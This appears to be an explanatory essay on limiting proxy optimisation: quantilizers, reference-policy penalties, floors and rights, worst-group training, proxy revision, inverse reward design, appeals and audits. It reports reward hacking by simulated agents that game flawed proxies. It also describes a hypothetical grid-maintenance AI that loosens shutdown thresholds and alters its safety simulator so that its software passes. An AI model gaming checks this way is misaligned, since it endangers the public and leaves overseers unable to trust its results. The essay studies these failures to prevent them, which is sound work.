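Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed the *quantilizer* as an alternative to systems that always choose the highest-scoring option. MIRI's announcement of her work, *New paper* (2015), gives the example of a system that has to make money on the stock market, with no regard for whether it causes a crash. A quantilizer starts from a trusted set of plans, such as those experienced officials would draw up. It ranks them by proxy score and picks one at random from the top fraction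 $q$.

Suppose 1 in 100,000 of the officials' plans would lead to a disaster. A pile of 100,000 plans then contains about one disastrous plan. In the worst case it also has the highest score, and a planner that maximises the score will certainly choose it. A quantilizer that picks from the best 1% is choosing among 1,000 plans, so its chance of disaster is at most 1 in 1,000, which is a hundred times the officials' own. More generally, if the officials' plans have an expected harm of $k$, the quantilizer's expected harm is at most

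$$\frac{k}{q}$$

The table assumes that the scores follow a normal distribution and gives them in standard deviations above the officials' average.

| The planner picks at random from | Average score | Chance of disaster, at most |
|---|---|---|
| All the plans | 0 | 1 in 100,000 |
| The best 10% | 1.8 | 1 in 10,000 |
| The best 1% | 2.7 | 1 in 1,000 |
| The best 0.1% | 3.4 | 1 in 100 |
| The best 0.01% | 4.0 | 1 in 10 |

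Each further step multiplies the possible risk by ten and adds less to the score than the step before. Even at a risk of 1 in 1,000 per decision, the chance of at least one disaster over 1,000 independent decisions could reach 63%, compared with 1% for the officials.

*Embedded Agency* (2019) compares the method to picking a random apple from a large heap with one rotten apple in it. It leaves open where a trusted policy comes from, how to estimate its expected error, and how much risk is acceptable. For the resident at 1, the choice of trusted policy matters most, because quantilizers guard against rare disasters but not against neglect that is already common. If officials leave her out of 5% of their plans, the bound allows a quantilizer to leave her out every time, because plans that omit her could make up the entire best 1%.

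The bound also assumes a limit on how far the proxy can underrate a plan, and *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) shows that the guarantee fails without that limit. Suppose officials make some low-scoring home visits that save lives nobody records. In the officials' average, these benefits can offset equally large unrecorded harms, and a quantilizer may drop the visits but keep the harms. Simply imitating the officials keeps both, so imitation still has a guarantee.

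Carey then tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks with flawed proxies. Systems that maximised the proxy gamed it in all three. One was rewarded for leaning forward and fell over instead of hopping along, and another trapped a pinball between two bumpers, where it bounced indefinitely. The quantilizers imitated only the highest-scoring recordings of human play, and they beat the maximisers on the true score in every task. But they clearly beat imitation of all the recordings only in the hopping task and did somewhat worse in the other two, although Carey claims in the abstract that quantilization outperformed the baselines. The pinball result is the most discouraging because the guarantee applied only to that task. Small samples may partly explain it, since the best 1% of Carey's 380 recorded pinball games is about four games.

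Choosing at random works best when most high-scoring options really are good. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) proves a version of this for an agent that sees false rewards in some of the situations it could settle in. The agent picks at random among all the situations whose observed reward reaches a threshold, and it loses little if few situations have false rewards. If 1% do, the best threshold is 0.9 out of a maximum reward of 1.

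Cross and colleagues, who also favour limiting optimisation, show that it helps if people would be fully satisfied with many different outcomes. Suppose a council would rate 100 of 1,000 possible care plans as perfect. A proxy's top-rated plans could all be disastrous only if it misjudged at least 101 plans, by underrating all 100 perfect ones and overrating at least one terrible one. But if a council scores plans by counting complaints, and its planner has more ways of silencing people than of helping them, a random choice from the best-scoring plans will probably be a bad one.

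### Staying close to ordinary behaviour

Laidlaw and colleagues define reward hacking relative to a *reference policy*, some existing way of behaving under which the proxy correlates with the true reward. A system is reward hacking if it optimises the proxy and gets less true reward than the reference policy would have. By this definition, a planner is reward hacking if it leaves the town worse off than before, but not if it improves the town less than it could have.

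To prevent this, they penalise a system for departing from the reference policy. Let $r$ be the correlation between proxy and true reward, and let $p$ be how much a new policy raises the proxy, in standard deviations. Let $\chi^2$ measure how much the situations it leads to differ from the usual ones, with 0 meaning no difference. The gain in true reward, also in standard deviations, is then at least

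$$\frac{p - \sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}}{r}$$

If the correlation between the proxy and the true reward is 0.8 and a policy raises the proxy by 1, the true reward rises by at least 0.5 when $\chi^2$ is 1, but could fall by 0.25 when $\chi^2$ is 4. If cars normally spend 0.1% of their time standing on a ramp and a policy keeps them there permanently, $\chi^2$ is 999 and the bound offers no protection.

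Laidlaw and colleagues found that penalising unusual situations generally prevented reward hacking better than penalising unusual actions, which is what developers of language models usually do. Standing still for a second is a normal action for a car on a ramp, even when the car never leaves and the resulting situation is strange.

The method needs a reference policy that people would be content for the planner to stay near, and Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues point out that one isn't always available. If the town's carers have always neglected the resident at 1, the method penalises a planner that starts sending someone to visit her, because the visits depart from ordinary behaviour.

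### How capable a planner should be

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) makes a more general case for limiting capability. It studies objectives that score outcomes rather than actions. In one example, an AI system maintains the software for an electricity grid and is scored on having few outages and passing periodic safety simulations. It loosens the thresholds that trigger protective shutdowns, then alters the simulator so that the software still passes. The danger comes from the system's competence, because a system that took random actions would struggle to get even one change accepted.

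Their main theorem gives the minimum amount of information that an objective must contain to be safe for a fully capable system. In the simplest version, every outcome is either safe or unsafe. Suppose one outcome in a thousand is safe, any particular outcome has a one-in-a-million chance of being achievable, and the designer wants at least half of the results to be safe. The objective must then contain at least about four million bits, or half a megabyte.

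Marklund and colleagues get impossible amounts by assuming that describing a single outcome takes terabytes and that the objective has to cover millions or billions of outcomes. They also assume that knowing whether one outcome is safe reveals nothing about the others, although an extended version allows some outcomes to resemble each other. Nobody has measured the numbers that determine how alarming the theorem is.

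Marklund and colleagues also prove a more hopeful result, which they call *Goldilocks' Law*: limited capability can make even a poor objective useful. However little information the designer supplies, some proxy and some level of optimisation pressure will make the system do better than it would by acting blindly, as long as some blind policies are better than others. A developer could limit the pressure by keeping the system close to a base policy or stopping its training early. The theorem doesn't give the right level of pressure, and the improvement could be tiny. Marklund and colleagues acknowledge that such limits also reduce what a system can achieve. A weaker planner might miss a change to the rota that would have given the resident at 1 a carer without making anyone else worse off.

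### Floors and rights

The council could also let the planner search as hard as it likes and forbid it to sacrifice anyone. A floor of $f$ does this by changing the planner's task to

$$\max \sum_i u_i \quad \text{subject to} \quad u_i \ge f \text{ for every resident } i$$

With a floor of 1, the planner can't take the carer away from the resident at 1, so the total stays at 60 instead of rising to 61. A floor lowers the total more when the people near it need more resources to gain the same welfare. In the example where A gets twice as much welfare from each unit of resources as B, giving all five units to A produces the largest total, 10. Guaranteeing B two points takes four points from A, so the total falls to 8.

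If the council replaced the floor with a penalty of three points for every point a resident is below it, the planner would still take the only point from the resident who has 1 whenever her neighbours gained a total of more than four points.

Rights can work as hard constraints in the same way. A right not to be killed, evicted or cut off without a hearing only forbids actions, so a planner can usually respect any number of such rights at once by leaving people alone. Guarantees of help, however, can conflict. If two residents both have a right to an ambulance within ten minutes but the town has only one crew, no plan can guarantee both rights. The software may then stop working or break whichever rule its programmers ranked last. The council has to decide beforehand how to relax the guarantees when they conflict, for instance by keeping the longest wait as short as possible. The planner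 should also report every breach so that the council can learn that the town needs a second crew.

In *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, Eckersley traces such conflicts to several impossibility theorems in ethics, which apply when a system must pursue objectives that can't be reduced to one another. Eckersley argues against rigid objective functions and for always keeping some uncertainty in the objective. A planner built that way could refer a conflict to a person instead of resolving it by formula, but the person would still have to decide where to send the only ambulance.

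A floor also needs a measurement, and that measurement is another proxy. The planner can immediately satisfy a floor of 5 by removing the residents at 1 and 3 from the records. A guarantee of ten hours of care a week can turn into ten five-minute visits, each logged as an hour. Because the planner looks for the easiest way to meet the constraint, it will tend to find any errors in the measurement. Asking the resident to confirm each visit would help, if she's able to.

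### Training for the worst-served group

In a system that recognises speech or predicts illness, developers can set the equivalent of a floor by training the system to minimise the highest error rate of any group instead of the average error. This means minimising $\max_g R_g$, where $R_g$ is the error rate for group $g$. If they don't know the groups, they can use Hashimoto and colleagues' method, which gives more weight to high-error cases and so protects any group above a certain size.

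Suppose this training cuts the error rate on the council's phone line from 50% to 20% for callers with the rare accent but raises it from 2% to 3% for everyone else. These are the results for 100,000 requests.

| The system minimises | Failed, common accents | Failed, rare accent | All failed requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average error | 1,980 | 500 | 2,480 |
| Error for the worst-served group | 2,970 | 200 | 3,170 |

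The line fails 300 fewer requests from callers with the rare accent and 990 more from other callers. That may still be a good trade, because people whose requests fail 3% of the time can try again, while those whose requests fail half the time may give up on the service. The council should know that it is making this trade.

Sagawa, Koh and colleagues (2020) found in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* that the method does little for a large network that learns all its training cases perfectly, because no group then has any training errors left to reduce. When they also limited how closely the network could fit its data, accuracy for the worst-served group rose by 10 to 40 percentage points on three tasks, while average accuracy stayed high. Protecting the worst-served group can therefore lower average accuracy only slightly. The gain still depends on having enough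 examples of the group, so it doesn't extend to a person unlike anyone else in the data.

### A welfare score that needed a floor

*The Human Utility Factor* (Kandasamy, 2026) proposes a single welfare score for deciding how much work a country should automate. The score multiplies three components: Agency (employment, adequate wages and what happens to the working hours that automation frees), Wellbeing (time for family and rest) and Economic Stability (average income adjusted for inequality). Multiplying them is meant to stop a gain in one component from making up for a loss in another, but it does so only when a component reaches zero. For example, a 43% rise in Wellbeing offsets a 30% fall in Agency.

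Kandasamy trained simulated agents for government, industry and the population, with this score as their reward. In a setting modelled on the United States, the agents automated 30 to 40 hours of work per person per week. Wellbeing roughly doubled because people had more free time. Agency fell from about 0.95 to around 0.7. The score reached 1.4 to 1.7, compared with about 1.05 to 1.15 for simpler agents that followed the solution Kandasamy had derived.

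Kandasamy reports that wages had fallen below a living wage, and concludes that regulators must enforce a minimum level of redistribution separately from the score. The advice is sensible, but the published figures don't establish the fall in wages, because Agency also drops when people lose working hours and don't get all of them back as time for family and rest. If automation replaced 35 working hours and people got half of them back, Agency would fall to about 0.65 even with good wages.

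The proposed floor also applies to society as a whole, so a country could redistribute enough on average and still leave someone with neither work nor help. The experiment did not test the floor by itself either. The simpler agents had a floor, but they also aimed for a moderate level of automation, which may entirely explain their better behaviour. The study is a useful example of a score that goes wrong under optimisation, but it provides little evidence that this floor would fix the problem.

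### Revising the proxy as the planner works

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that an incomplete proxy can keep improving true utility if the person in charge regularly replaces it. Each time, she should measure whatever would currently add the most utility for the resources it takes. In the example with A and B, that means measuring whoever is worse off.

Suppose the planner has been maximising A's welfare and has reached 9 for A and 4.4 for B, a total of 13.4. The council now tells it to maximise B's welfare. The planner moves resources to B, and the total rises until it peaks with both at about 7.07. If the council doesn't check again soon, the planner carries on until B has 10 and A has nothing.

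The guarantee therefore holds only if the planner changes things slowly enough for people to react, and if whatever it takes from unmeasured people goes to measured ones instead of being wasted. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell add that the planner must not make it harder for people to change its objective.

Another safeguard is to require the planner to leave everything outside the proxy exactly as it is. If both residents started at 6, the planner would use the spare resources to raise A to 8 and stop there. Any rise in a suitable proxy is then a real improvement. If the council also revises the proxy regularly, each time letting the planner trade only between the most and least valuable uses of resources, the town eventually reaches the best possible state.

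In either case, somebody has to know how B is doing even though she isn't in the proxy. That is a lot to assume about a resident with no phone, fixed address or file. Revising the proxy also can't undo some harms, such as B dying between two checks.

### Treating the objective as evidence

A planner can allow for gaps in its objective before anyone has reported one. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) call their method for this *inverse reward design*. They assume that designers write an objective that works in the setting they have in mind. The planner then considers which true goals would have made that objective a reasonable choice:

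$$P(\text{true goal} \mid \text{stated objective}) \propto P(\text{stated objective} \mid \text{true goal}) \times P(\text{true goal})$$

In their example, a designer writes an objective for a robot that crosses grass and dirt, and the robot later comes across lava. The objective doesn't cover lava, so the robot can't rule out that lava is terrible, and a cautious robot goes around it. Similarly, a council might choose average speed as its objective while thinking of roads where every car merges. It would have written the same objective whether it cared about speed itself or about getting everyone home. Leaving a car on the ramp is good for speed but terrible for getting everyone home, so a cautious planner lets the car merge.

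But a planner can be uncertain only about goals it can represent. If its model of the town has no variable for B's welfare, it can't consider the possibility that the council cares about her. A planner that avoids everything unfamiliar out of caution will also avoid some good ideas.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues' repair method instead corrects the proxy after it has gone wrong. A judge compares pairs of outcomes, one from a planner trained on the proxy and the other from a safe reference policy, which needn't be very good. Where the judge's choice matches the proxy's ranking, the method changes the scores as little as possible. Where they differ, it favors lowering the score of the outcome the judge rejected, because most known cases of reward hacking come from proxies that overrate something. It then trains a new planner on the corrected objective and repeats the comparison. In Pan and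 colleagues' simulations, the method did at least as well as every alternative tested and needed substantially fewer comparisons.

A stranded car is easier to notice when the two outcomes are seen together, but the judgment depends largely on who makes it. In the invented example with twenty cars, nineteen drivers get home two minutes earlier if the last one waits on the ramp. If each driver judged only her own journey, nineteen of the twenty would prefer the outcome with the stranded car, and the method would support the bad proxy instead of correcting it.

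### Notice, reasons and appeal

People can get a decision about themselves corrected only if they know about it, understand the reasons for it, and can reach someone with the power to change it. European data protection law gives people the right to contest some fully automated decisions and have a human review them.

Appeals often succeed when people make them. The inspector general of the US health department reported in 2018 that private Medicare insurers overturned 75% of the refusals that people appealed against, but that patients and providers appealed against only about 1% of refusals. KFF, a health policy research organisation, found that in 2023 patients or their doctors appealed against 11.7% of refusals to approve treatment in advance, and that insurers at least partly reversed 81.7% of the refusals under appeal. People with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, so these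 figures don't show that most refusals were wrong. But they suggest that a low number of appeals is weak evidence of how well a system works.

The benefits test flags 49,500 honest claimants. About 370 of them would clear their names at the rates from the 2018 report, or about 4,700 at the rates from 2023, and most of the others would bear the loss.

A successful appeal may also change nothing for anyone else. Under the Robodebt scheme, the Australian government calculated welfare debts by averaging people's annual income across the year, and many of the debts didn't exist. By 2017, tribunal members had ruled in individual cases that such debts had no legal basis. The government didn't appeal against these rulings, but it kept raising debts the same way until November 2019. In 2020 it agreed to refund about 470,000 of them. Every successful appeal should therefore lead the office to look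 for similar cases, and enough successful appeals should suspend the system.

### Independent audit

An audit can reach people who never appeal, because the auditor chooses the cases. If an auditor investigated 100 of the 58,500 flagged claims, chosen at random, about 85 would be honest, and the share of honest claims in the sample would normally be within seven percentage points of the share among all flagged claims. The auditor should also look for people missing from the data, for example by comparing the planner's list of residents with independent records of addresses and deaths.

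Laws that require audits don't always produce them. Since 2023, New York City has required employers that use certain automated hiring tools to publish a bias audit and notify applicants. *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024) checked 391 employers and found audits for 18 and notices for 13. Employers largely decide for themselves whether the law covers their tools, so the researchers couldn't tell how many were breaking it. If an office can decide whether it needs an audit, auditors may never see the worst systems.

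### The car, the removed residents and the claimant

These remedies would have helped in different cases.

| Failure | Pursuing the proxy less hard | Changing the objective | Correcting it later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car blocked on the ramp | Yes, because ordinary drivers merge | Yes, with a limit on each car's wait | Yes, if the judge considers the ramp |
| Residents removed from the count | Only if officials rarely remove people | Yes, with a fixed list | Only if someone looks for them |
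| Honest claimant wrongly flagged | Hardly | Yes, if payments continue during the investigation | Yes, through appeals and random checks |

For the blocked car, the fix with the best evidence is to stay close to ordinary driving. It worked in simulation, and nobody had to foresee that a car might stop on the ramp. A limit on waiting times would also work, but only if somebody had thought to set one.

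Staying close to ordinary behaviour wouldn't have protected the Beijing petitioners, because removing people had become ordinary for many local officials. A floor without a fixed list of residents can make removal more attractive, since it's often cheaper to remove a poor resident than to raise her to the floor. A fixed list takes away that incentive, and an audit can check that the list is complete. Appeals may help someone the planner has moved to another town, but they can't help someone who has died.

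The test wrongly flags about 5% of honest people, and a less determined search wouldn't change that, so the claimant's case has little to do with optimisation pressure. It would help her most to keep receiving her money until someone has investigated. If the benefit is €1,000 a month and an investigation takes three months, paying all the flagged claimants in the meantime would give €27 million to fraudulent ones, though the office could later recover some of it. Stopping the payments would withhold €148.5 million from honest people.
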